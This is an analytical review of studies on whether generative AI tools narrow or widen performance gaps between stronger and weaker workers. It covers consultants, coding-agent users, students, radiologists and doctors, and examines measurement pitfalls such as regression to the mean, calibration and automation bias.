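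When output depends on multiplying a worker's skills at two tasks, a tool that does only one of the tasks can narrow the gap between workers at first and widen it as the tool improves. Suppose output is the square root of the product of the two skills. A strong worker with skills of 9 and 16 produces 12, and a weak one with skills of 4 and 9 produces 6. A level 9 tool for the first task raises the weak worker's output to 9 and leaves the strong worker's at 12, so the gap falls from 6 to 3. With a level 16 tool, the outputs are 16 and 12, a gap of 4, and with a level 64 tool they are 32 and 24, a gap of 8. The gap grows because once the tool does the first task for both workers, each improvement multiplies the effect of their skill on the second task, where the strong worker is still ahead. If the outputs of the two tasks were added instead, the gap would stop changing once both workers used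 the tool for the first task.

Benzell and Myers conclude that an experiment finding a narrower gap today may not predict the effect of a better tool. That warning depends on their measuring the gap as a difference in output. In the example with multiplication, the strong worker produces twice as much as the weak one at first, then a third more at every later level. The difference in output eventually grows again, while the ratio stays at its lower value.

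The gap disappears once tools outperform everyone at both tasks. Benzell and Myers caution that real jobs still contain tasks no tool can do, so some inequality would remain. They also find that the gap narrows faster when tools improve evenly across tasks than when they become excellent at one and lag at the others.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) found that moving to a better AI model reduced the gap between high- and low-performing users. This fits the prediction that the gap narrows at first as tools improve, but a single upgrade can't show whether it would later widen.

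### Whether the same people are good at every task

The gap between workers A and B reopens only because they have opposite strengths. If A had been at least as good as B on every task, a tool equally good at all three could never have helped A more than B, so the gap between their totals could only have shrunk. The effect of a tool therefore depends partly on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

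Benzell and Myers looked for this correlation in the SAT scores of 1,618 employed Americans. Maths and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.61 overall. It was nearly 0.8 in some fields, such as professional and administrative services, and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in others, including legal services. They found no industry or occupation where it was negative. Other researchers have found negative correlations between social and manual skills, from about −0.4 to −0.6.

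Most experiments have tested tools that do mental work better than the weakest workers but not as well as the best. If skills at mental work are positively correlated with one another, the model predicts that such tools will narrow the gap between workers, as most of the experiments found. This only weakly supports the model, because its creators already knew these results. SAT scores are also only an indirect measure of skill at answering customers or writing code. A proper test would measure participants' skill at each part of a job before giving them the tool.

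Hiring can reverse the correlation between skills. Suppose a firm hires only people who would produce about the same amount overall. A poor writer will get in only by being good at analysis, so the better writers inside the firm will tend to be the worse analysts, even if the two skills go together in the wider population. Benzell and Myers show that this always happens if firms sort workers perfectly by output, though they expect real hiring to be messier. The same tool might therefore narrow the gap among all applicants for a job and widen it among those hired.

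The model doesn't account for people who do worse with a tool, because workers in it hand over a task only when the tool is better at it. Yet the weaker Kenyan owners lost revenue, and the best support workers at Alibaba got lower ratings. Benzell and Myers acknowledge leaving out differences in how well people use the technology.

Such differences could easily change the result. In the first example, if B can't tell where the level 4 tool is better and lets it do everything, B's output is 12 instead of 18. The gap with A then doubles from 3 to 6 instead of closing. The same mistake wouldn't lower B's output with a tool at level 7 or above, because that tool is at least as good as B on every task.

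### Consultants and a task designed to defeat the tool

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when professionals can't easily tell which tasks a tool does well. The experiment, run in 2023, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of its consultants below management level. It used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which was the most capable model available at the time but is far behind today's, so the results are best read as history.

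All the consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on writing good prompts. The consultants had an incentive to do well, because the top 20% of performers earned a mention to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost credit that counted towards their bonuses.

About half the consultants had to propose a new shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, ranging from dividing up the market to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of task. The questions had no single correct answer, and business students graded the responses.

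The other half had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They got a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, which contained details that changed how a careful reader would interpret the numbers. The researchers had adjusted this case until GPT-4 got it wrong when someone simply pasted in the instructions and documents.

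| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: average grade (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the product task, people with AI worked faster and produced better answers. Business students graded the answers first, and footwear design experts who regraded them saw an even larger improvement. The gains remained after the researchers controlled for spelling and grammar errors, so the graders weren't just rewarding tidier text.

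On the brand case, people with AI were much more likely to be wrong. Those who had both GPT-4 and training did worst, though the gap between them and people who had only GPT-4 could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found recommendations made with AI more persuasive, including the wrong ones. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have had trouble spotting the mistakes.

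The researchers built the experiment's only brand case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, which means the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such problems. It also doesn't establish that the tool widened any gap on this case, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues report an average loss across all the consultants, and the strongest may have lost as much as the weakest.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that on the product task, consultants using AI improved by 31% if they had scored in the bottom half on the first task and by 11% if they had scored in the top half. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 working paper put the gains at 43% and 17%. Both pairs of figures look like strong evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger consultants.

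### How measurement can make a gap seem to close

Each pair of percentages compares AI users' scores on the shoe task with their own scores on the first task, which was to invent a drink and plan its launch. The researchers also used those first scores to divide people into a weaker and a stronger half, so the figures may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of people who do unusually badly on one test to do better on the next.

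Suppose everyone in an office has the same skill and would score 50 on a test, but luck adds or subtracts 10 points each time. On the first test, half the staff score 40 and half score 60. Everyone then gets a tool that adds 15 points. Luck on the second test doesn't depend on luck on the first, so both halves average 65. The half that first scored 40 has gained 25 points, or 63%, and the half that first scored 60 has gained 5 points, or 8%. The tool seems to have closed a large gap, although it helped everyone equally and there was no difference in skill.

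Real tests measure some skill as well as luck, so the effect is usually smaller. If scores on two tests are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, about half of any gap between groups chosen by their first scores will disappear on the second test, even if nobody uses a tool.

Consultants' scores on the first task at Boston Consulting Group only weakly predicted their scores on the second. Among those with the same access to AI, each extra point on the drink task went with about 0.17 extra points on the shoe task. If the same was true of those without AI, the gap between the top and bottom halves would have shrunk by more than four fifths even without the tool. Grades were also more spread out among consultants with AI. The standard deviations were 0.61 and 0.52 in the two groups that had it and 0.45 in the group that didn't. Narrowing the gap would normally reduce the spread, though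 differences in how people used the tool could have increased it again.

The experiment clearly shows that GPT-4 improved the average quality of work on the product task, but it gives little evidence that weaker consultants gained more. Noy and Zhang's writing experiment is more convincing because they also measured how well earlier grades predicted later ones among people without ChatGPT. Cruces and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping people by schooling, which doesn't depend on how well they did on one test.

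Reporting the gains as percentages also makes the weaker half's improvement look larger, because the same number of points is a larger share of a lower starting score. This adds to any effect of regression to the mean, but it can't explain the gap between 31% and 11% on its own. For both halves to have gained the same number of points, the stronger half would have had to start with scores 2.8 times as high, which is very unlikely among consultants who had all passed the same selective hiring process.

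Score ceilings are the other common trap, and a ceiling can be lower than the highest possible score. Graders may rarely give more than 8 out of 10, or a marking scheme may reward correct points but give nothing extra for original ones.

AI can narrow gaps even when outcomes have no maximum, as scores on graded tests do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured customer problems solved per hour, which has no fixed maximum, and found the largest gains among the weakest support workers. The lack of a maximum therefore can't by itself explain the different result among the Kenyan owners, who reported revenue and profit. A ceiling also can't explain why the people with the most room to improve sometimes gain the least, as *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found among novices who were poor at working with AI. In the same study, AI narrowed gaps between learners with different grades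 or prior knowledge, so whether it levelled depended on which difference between people the researchers looked at.

### Who has to check the output

Dang and Nguyen propose a rule for predicting whether a tool will narrow or widen a gap. It depends on the judgement burden, their term for the expertise and effort someone needs to tell good AI output from bad. The burden is heavy when the quality of the output varies and users have to check it themselves. In that case, Dang and Nguyen expect stronger users to gain more because they are better at checking. If the provider guarantees the quality, they expect weaker users to gain more, because those users get help they lacked without having to know which parts to trust.

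The rule fits several results. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from successful workers' conversations, so its suggestions already contained much of the judgment. The Kenyan business owners got a long list of ideas and had to choose among them.

The Argentine experiment fits less well, because the gap narrowed even though nobody checked the assistant's answers before participants saw them. Dang and Nguyen can reasonably reply that the burden was light because the assistant was reliably good at that kind of problem. But if researchers decide that a tool was reliable only after seeing that it narrowed the gap, their reasoning is circular and no result could count against the rule. To avoid this, they would need to measure the tool's accuracy beforehand, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did when they chose their two tasks.

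Dang and Nguyen tested part of the rule in a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. The course is half microeconomics and half macroeconomics, and a single exam gives up to 50 marks for each. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that works from documents the user uploads, to turn slides and readings into podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides with quizzes.

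A teaching assistant whom the students knew compared all of the tool's output with the course materials and had the tool redo whatever was vague or didn't match. The first drafts were not good enough to release. The finished materials carried her name and were labeled as verified by a person. They took roughly two and a half hours of work over five weeks, most of it spent on checking.

The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year had 85 students, and the researchers compared how marks changed in the two halves.

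| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics, average mark | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| Macroeconomics, average mark | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| Microeconomics, students below 30 | 6 | 16 |
| Macroeconomics, students below 30 | 20 | 9 |
| Microeconomics, standard deviation | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Macroeconomics, standard deviation | 7.1 | 5.0 |

A mark of 30 out of 50 is the boundary for an upper-second-class result, which many British employers and postgraduate courses ask for. The number of students below it fell by 11 in macroeconomics and rose by 10 in microeconomics. Dang and Nguyen assume that without the materials, the number would also have risen by 10 in macroeconomics. On that assumption, the materials kept 21 of the 85 students above the boundary, a difference of 24.7 percentage points.

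The estimated gain in the average mark was 2.3, and about three quarters of it came from the weakest fifth of students. The researchers found no significant effect on the chance of passing any threshold above 31. Much higher marks were possible, so the exam's maximum can't explain why the effect stopped there. Dang and Nguyen suggest that the materials had no more to offer beyond that point, since they covered the slides, while the highest marks went to students who could apply the ideas to unfamiliar cases.

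The rule predicts this pattern, but almost half of the 21 students come from worse results in microeconomics, not better ones in macroeconomics. Students revised for both halves at the same time, so some may have spent longer on macroeconomics because it had podcasts and quizzes, and done worse in microeconomics as a result. Dang and Nguyen point out that this should have weakened the correlation between a student's two marks, which instead rose from 0.28 to 0.48. But that rise could be due to chance, and they don't rule out that some students shifted their revision time.

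Regression to the mean could also have affected the whole class. Marks in macroeconomics were unusually spread out in 2023/24, and the later spread of 5.0 is close to both figures for microeconomics. If the first year had unusually many poor results, fewer students would have scored below 30 the next year even without the materials. Dang and Nguyen still found a difference of 19.9 points after removing the eight lowest-scoring macroeconomics students of 2023/24, so a few very low marks don't explain the result. But they had only one earlier year for comparison, so they can't tell what a normal year looks like.

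Even if the materials did help the weakest students, the checking may not have been the reason. Podcasts, quizzes and a summary of the slides could help a struggling student whoever produces them. In interviews, students said the label let them concentrate on learning instead of looking for errors, and one said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (her graduate teaching assistant). The checking seems to have mattered to some students, but the interviews don't measure how much it raised anyone's marks.

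*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) offers a rough comparison, because the students used AI directly. Access raised their average test score from 56% to about 63%. Most of the improvement was in the middle of the range, and the lowest and highest scores hardly changed. The result at the bottom fits the idea that the weakest students struggle to use unchecked output. But the rule also predicts that the strongest students gain the most, and there was little sign of this.

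These students took a different test on different material, so comparing them with the economics class can't settle the question. Dang and Nguyen propose giving everyone in a course the same AI materials, except that a random half would get a version that a tutor has checked and corrected. If the rule is right, the weakest students should gain less from the unchecked version, or nothing at all.

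## Which skill matters: subject knowledge, practice with the tool, or knowing one's limits

Dang and Nguyen expect people who have to check a tool's output themselves to gain more if they are good at checking. That ability could come from subject knowledge, interaction skill or calibration, and each would need different training.

### Knowing the subject when an agent writes the code

The largest study of subject knowledge is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, which covers about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or Claude Code. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users therefore made decisions mostly about the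 problem and left most of the programming to Claude Code.

Sessions rated intermediate or higher reached verified success in 28 to 33% of cases, compared with 15% for novices, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. A working grasp of the subject therefore seems to bring most of the benefit. On a looser standard, at least partial success, the figures were 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for those rated intermediate or higher. All these comparisons are between sessions on the same subject, with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value, so the differences don't simply reflect experts choosing easier tasks.

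Experts also recovered from problems more often. Among sessions with problems such as errors or failed tests, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

Knowing how to program mattered less than one might expect. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. For partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. But the two groups weren't all attempting the same programs. A lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in a folder of contracts may be much simpler than an engineer's change to a banking system. Lawyers who try a coding agent are probably also more comfortable with computers than most lawyers.

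The study's main weakness is that the same model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. A smooth session may have made the user look more expert. The criteria for the two ratings also overlap. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success was that tests passed. A user who asks Claude to run tests can therefore score higher on both, even if the work is no better.

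Novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require passing tests, so this overlap can't explain the whole difference. Another overlap has the opposite effect, because users who correct Claude look more expert, but pushing back on its output also counts as a sign of failure. Anthropic checked some of the model's other labels against automatic records. For example, over 90% of sessions labelled as writing or changing code did change code, but such records can't show whether a user understood the subject.

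### Outsiders who tried to write marketing articles

Occupation is a cruder measure of subject knowledge, but researchers can record it before anyone uses the tool. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) compared people from three occupations at IG, a British financial trading firm. They recruited 12 web analysts who regularly wrote investing articles for the firm's website, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as programmers and data scientists, according to Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

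All participants planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use the firm's own AI tool. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average grades IG executives gave, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
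| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders planned articles about as well as the analysts. The marketers also wrote them about as well, but the technologists didn't. The technologists' articles scored 3.42 without AI, so the tool did nothing for their grades. (Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI, which makes little difference.)

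Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, attribute the result to how people edited the AI's drafts. Marketers could tell which parts were good and improve the rest. Technologists edited the drafts like technical documents, cutting phrases that sounded like marketing, removing invitations to sign up, and making the articles too short to do well in search results. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

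Harvard Business Review adds that many technologists pasted in the AI's text. Others may have made harmful edits. If the raw drafts were already as good as the marketers' finished articles, the technologists who copied them should have matched the marketers. If the drafts were mediocre, the technologists' main failing was that they couldn't improve them. Grading the unedited drafts would help settle this.

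Candelon and Bojinov describe the technologists as highly capable with AI tools. If so, that skill didn't make up for their lack of marketing knowledge. But writing software with AI may not teach someone how to get a good article out of it.

The tool may still have saved the technologists time. Across all the groups, people with AI took an average of 22 minutes per article, compared with 87 minutes for people without it. If the technologists saved roughly as much, they produced equally good articles much faster.

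The groups were also small. If the 12 analysts were split evenly, six worked with AI and six without. With so few people, the marketers and analysts could differ noticeably in skill and still get similar average grades. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the technologists gained little in quality than that the marketers fully caught up.

### Whether people get better with practice

In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) looked at practice by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. It used conversations from one week in February, and Claude judged whether each had succeeded.

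People who had used Claude for longer were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They might have been asking for things Claude does well, so the researchers also compared conversations within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, and the gap fell to 3 points. It was 4 points when they also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

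People who had used Claude longer also went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, though it acknowledges that early adopters may always have been more skilled with technology.

The data also leave out people who signed up and then stopped using Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%, and nobody ever improves. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second stop using Claude within six months, the average among those who remain is about 73%, an apparent improvement of 3 points.

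Comparing people within the same type of task doesn't remove this problem, because people who get poor results from a task are most likely to stop bringing it to Claude. Following the same people from the day they sign up would be better, as long as researchers compared each person's early and later conversations on similar tasks with the same model.

Time since sign-up is also a poor measure of practice. Someone may have opened an account a year ago and used it twice, while a new user may have spent two years with ChatGPT. This probably makes the benefit of practice look smaller than it is, whereas self-selection and the loss of dissatisfied users probably make it look larger. We therefore can't use the 3 to 5 points to estimate how much a person would gain from six months of use.

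Both this study and the Claude Code study come from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and in both, a Claude model judged whether Claude had done the job. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people without a programming background can succeed and that users improve over time. It is open about most of the weaknesses described here. But researchers don't read individual transcripts, to protect users' privacy, so nobody can check a sample of the ratings by hand.

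### Students who were good at working with AI

A trial at Texas A&M University measured interaction skill more directly. For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan asked 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. The researchers randomly assigned them to study with the free version of ChatGPT or with textbooks, videos, or anything else except a language model. They all took tests before and after.

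Students with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final test, compared with 48% for the others. The benefit was larger among students who were better at working with AI. Neither grades nor earlier knowledge of the subject made a statistically significant difference to how much ChatGPT helped. Students who knew little about the subject gained the most if they were good at working with AI, but much less if they weren't.

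This is the best evidence here that interaction skill matters in its own right, but the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured it. They list it in one place among the abilities students rated in a survey beforehand, but say elsewhere that they inferred it from behaviour rather than asking students to rate it. This matters because someone who feels comfortable with ChatGPT may not be good at using it. And if the researchers used behaviour from the three days of study, the measure may partly reflect how hard each student worked.

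The result for earlier knowledge is also less clear than it sounds, because a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. In a further analysis, students who started with very little knowledge showed no obvious extra benefit from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan think these students may not have known what to ask or when an explanation was incomplete, so earlier knowledge may have mattered.

Uneven dropout could also have affected the results. Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT, and nine left the group with it. If weaker or less motivated students were more likely to leave, the remaining students in the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

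Some beginners with ChatGPT also got a concept map, an outline of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45%, versus 38% for those who used ChatGPT without one. Their scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The map seemed to help students with little interaction skill the most. Both the higher average and the larger benefit for these students were only weakly significant (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10), so they could be due to chance.

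If the effect is real, knowing a little about how a subject fits together can partly make up for a lack of skill with the tool. A beginner who has never heard of attention, a central mechanism in language models, won't think to ask ChatGPT about it unless a map of the subject shows it to them. Extra practice didn't have the same effect. Another group of beginners had to study for four hours a day instead of three and averaged only 37%.

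### Knowing how often you are right

Someone can know a subject fairly well and be good with AI, yet still overrule the tool at the wrong moments. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people with an accurate sense of their own ability use AI better. They define calibration as:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

The vertical bars take the absolute value of the gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size lower the score equally. Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero.

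Suppose a woman looks at four photographs and puts the chance that each person is over 21 at 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%. The last two answers mean she is 60% and 70% confident that those people are under 21, so her average confidence across the four is 75%. If she is right about three of them, her accuracy is also 75%, and her calibration (accuracy minus confidence) is zero. If she is right about only two, her calibration is −25 points.

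Because the measure uses averages, it can miss mistakes that cancel out. Someone who is 95% confident about half the photographs and 55% confident about the rest also has an average confidence of 75%. If he gets 75% of each half right, his calibration score is perfect, although he trusts himself too much on the first half and too little on the second.

Caplin and colleagues asked 732 Americans to judge 160 photographs in this way. They randomly chose 493 of them to see an AI's estimate for half the photographs, and the others never saw one. The researchers measured everyone's accuracy and calibration on the other half, so a lucky or unlucky run couldn't affect both a person's measured skill and their result with AI.

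Almost 80% of people working without the AI were overconfident, and average confidence in this group exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of them. Access to the AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had access would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answers.

Less accurate people gained more from the AI. Among people with the same accuracy, better-calibrated ones gained more. Each additional standard deviation of calibration went with an extra 1.35 points of benefit. The table shows the gains that the researchers' estimates imply for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

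| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate alone | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| More accurate alone | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it. Underconfident people lost more when it was wrong, because they followed it too readily. Accounting for scores on a short reasoning test barely changed the estimate for calibration, so the calibration measure isn't just measuring general intelligence.

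Caplin and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy. They measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between someone who did better than 75% of people and someone who did better than only 25%. AI reduced this gap from 5.84 points to 3.86, a fall of 34%. With AI and perfect calibration, the gap would be 2.30 points, 61% smaller than without AI. Calibration would narrow the gap further because the least accurate people, who had most to gain from the AI, also tended to be among the worst calibrated.

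This estimate assumes that people who learned to be better calibrated would use AI as well as those who already are. The experiment randomly assigned the AI but not calibration, and well-calibrated people may also be more careful in ways the researchers didn't measure. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the version published in *Management Science*, makes the same main claims.

Participants also knew more about the AI than most users do. The researchers told them that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its stated probabilities were reliable. In ordinary work, people have to judge the tool's accuracy as well as their own, and they can badly misjudge its effects, as experienced developers did when they estimated how AI had changed their speed.

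### The same test with radiologists

Guessing ages takes no training, so calibration might matter less among professionals with years of practice. In a paper dated November 2026, Martin, who also worked on the photograph study, looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays. He counted each probability above 50% as a yes and the rest as a no. These answers matched the experts' verdict 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it.

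Martin estimated how much each trait was associated with radiologists' improvement when they used AI, in percentage points per standard deviation of the trait.

| What the analysis includes | Accuracy without AI | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (*p* = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (*p* = 0.960) |
| Both together | −0.685 (*p* = 0.005) | 0.493 (*p* = 0.026) |

Calibration on its own therefore had no association with improvement. It was associated with improvement only among radiologists with similar accuracy, because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. The three rows of the table imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits. A radiologist who was one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.49 points from that, but was typically also more accurate, which offset the gain by about the same amount.

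A difference of 0.49 points is small in practice, about one extra correct judgement in every 200. It looks large only when compared with the average improvement of 0.52 points.

The result is also fragile. Martin checked how far his findings depended on each of the original experiment's three designs, on how he measured calibration, and on how he weighted the radiologists.

| Radiologists or method | Accuracy | Calibration |
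|---|---|---|
| First design only (159 radiologists) | −0.748 (*p* = 0.061) | 0.481 (*p* = 0.174) |
| Second design only (33) | −0.412 (*p* = 0.004) | 0.153 (*p* = 0.302) |
| Third design only (35) | −0.697 (*p* = 0.052) | 0.812 (*p* = 0.009) |
| First and second designs (192) | −0.654 (*p* = 0.026) | 0.393 (*p* = 0.132) |
| All, each radiologist given equal weight | −0.704 (*p* = 0.015) | 0.501 (*p* = 0.054) |
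| All, calibration checked within ten bands of probability | −0.655 (*p* = 0.029) | 0.363 (*p* = 0.238) |

Calibration is no longer statistically significant once the third design is left out, although the direction of the estimates never changes and smaller groups give less certain results. In the third design, radiologists saw the AI's estimate when they looked at the same X-rays for a second time, so some of their improvement may have come from the second look. Well-calibrated radiologists may just be better at knowing which of their first answers to reconsider.

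The check within ten bands compares the probabilities radiologists gave with how often a condition was present, separately for each band from low to high probability. This makes mistakes less likely to cancel out. The association with calibration was weaker on this measure and could be due to chance.

Martin reports that Yu and colleagues had already used the same data in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper and found that how well radiologists did alone didn't consistently predict how much AI helped them. They studied 140 radiologists and measured performance directly from the probabilities, without converting them to yes-or-no answers. Martin's result for accuracy alone, which just misses significance, is compatible with theirs. The disagreement is about whether a clearer pattern appears when the analysis includes calibration. When Martin used a list of 140 radiologists that may match Yu and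 colleagues' sample, neither accuracy (*p* = 0.195) nor calibration (*p* = 0.246) was significant, even with both in the analysis.

The photograph study remains the better evidence for calibration. It had a comparison group that never used AI, the photographs had right answers, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Martin's analysis wasn't registered in advance, and it only suggests that the pattern may extend to experts.

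### How far the three skills can be separated

None of these studies measured all three skills in the same people, and their measures overlap. For example, precise instructions raise Anthropic's expertise rating, but an accountant can give precise instructions about reconciliation only because she knows the rules. In the Texas trial, interaction skill correlated with test scores at 0.46, so students who were better at using AI also tended to know more.

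Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, give some idea of how subject knowledge and interaction skill are connected. They had 318 university students study game theory or Python and then take an exam without AI. A random two thirds could use a GPT model while studying. The researchers recorded whether these students tried problems themselves before asking the AI, checked its answers and corrected its errors, copied its answers, or ignored it.

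Students with more relevant background knowledge, such as mathematics for game theory, were more likely to try, check and correct. These habits statistically accounted for about 19% of the link between background knowledge and exam scores in game theory, and 32% in Python. The figures don't prove that knowledge caused the better habits, because more motivated students may both know more and check more. But knowledge probably helps, since a student who can't do the algebra is unlikely to notice when the AI gets it wrong.

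Calibration and accuracy are hard to separate for a different reason. Accuracy is part of the formula for calibration, so if two people are equally confident and both overconfident, the more accurate one is automatically better calibrated. Researchers can separate calibration from accuracy only by comparing people with similar accuracy and different confidence, and the high correlation among the radiologists allows few such comparisons.

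The researchers nevertheless recommend different kinds of training. Candelon and Bojinov want companies to teach the basics of the subject, and Anand and Idan want short courses in working with AI. Caplin and colleagues suggest calibration training, and cite earlier studies in which it worked, sometimes in under an hour. Of these experiments, the one using concept maps in Texas came closest to testing such advice. A firm could learn more by giving each kind of training to a random third of its staff and comparing how much the same tool improved their work.

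## Whether skilled operators catch the tool's mistakes

Organizations that keep a person in charge of an AI tool usually expect that person to catch its mistakes. How well a skilled operator can do this depends on the kind of mistake. An accountant sees at once that a balance sheet doesn't balance, but she has to go back to the invoices and redo much of the work to find out whether the tool has put a payment in the wrong year. Some errors go uncaught because the few specialists who could find them don't have time to look, such as a gap in a long mathematical proof.

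Operators who know the subject can also spot more errors at a glance. A data scientist may see a flaw in a statistical model within a minute, while a designer working alone may have no way of finding it. But even experts have to redo some of the work to find the less obvious errors.

### When checking is worth the time

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. An AI tool does it almost instantly but is sometimes wrong. Checking its work takes 20 minutes and finds every error, and when the operator finds one, she does the task herself and gets it right. If the tool's error rate is *p* and an error that slips through costs *C* minutes to put right later, her average cost per task is:

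- 30 minutes if she ignores the tool
- *p* × *C* if she accepts its work unchecked
- 20 + 30*p* if she checks it

Checking the tool's work is better than ignoring the tool only if *p* is below one third, and better than accepting the work unchecked only if *C* is more than 30 + 20/*p*.

| Tool's error rate | Checking beats accepting if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 minutes |
| 10% | 230 minutes |
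| 20% | 130 minutes |
| Over 33% | Never check: do the task by hand, or accept the work if errors are cheap |

If a tool is wrong one time in ten, checking its output saves time only when a missed error would waste nearly four hours or more. Checking an internal memo for typos isn't worth the time.

Real checks also miss some errors. If the operator catches only half the errors of that same tool, checking is never the fastest choice. She should accept the work if an error would waste less than 300 minutes, and otherwise do the task by hand. In general, a check that takes two thirds as long as the task is worth doing only if it catches more than two thirds of the errors.

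This assumes that the operator could do the task herself. A novice often can't, and has to choose between accepting the work and finding someone who can judge it. Eisele (2026) adds in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise* that the decision depends on whether a mistake can be undone and who else relies on the system.

### Doctors who got faulty advice

Researchers can measure the share of errors that professionals catch by planting errors in a tool's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this kind in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o.

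Half the doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the faulty advice probably lost more.

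The course didn't make doctors immune to bad advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken it, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

Doctors may accept wrong answers partly because they check whether a cited source seems to support the answer, and this quick check sometimes misleads them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a doctor's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor switched 77% of the time if a cited source seemed to support the model, and 34% of the time if none did. But when the doctor was right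 and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 35% of the time if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 92% if none did.

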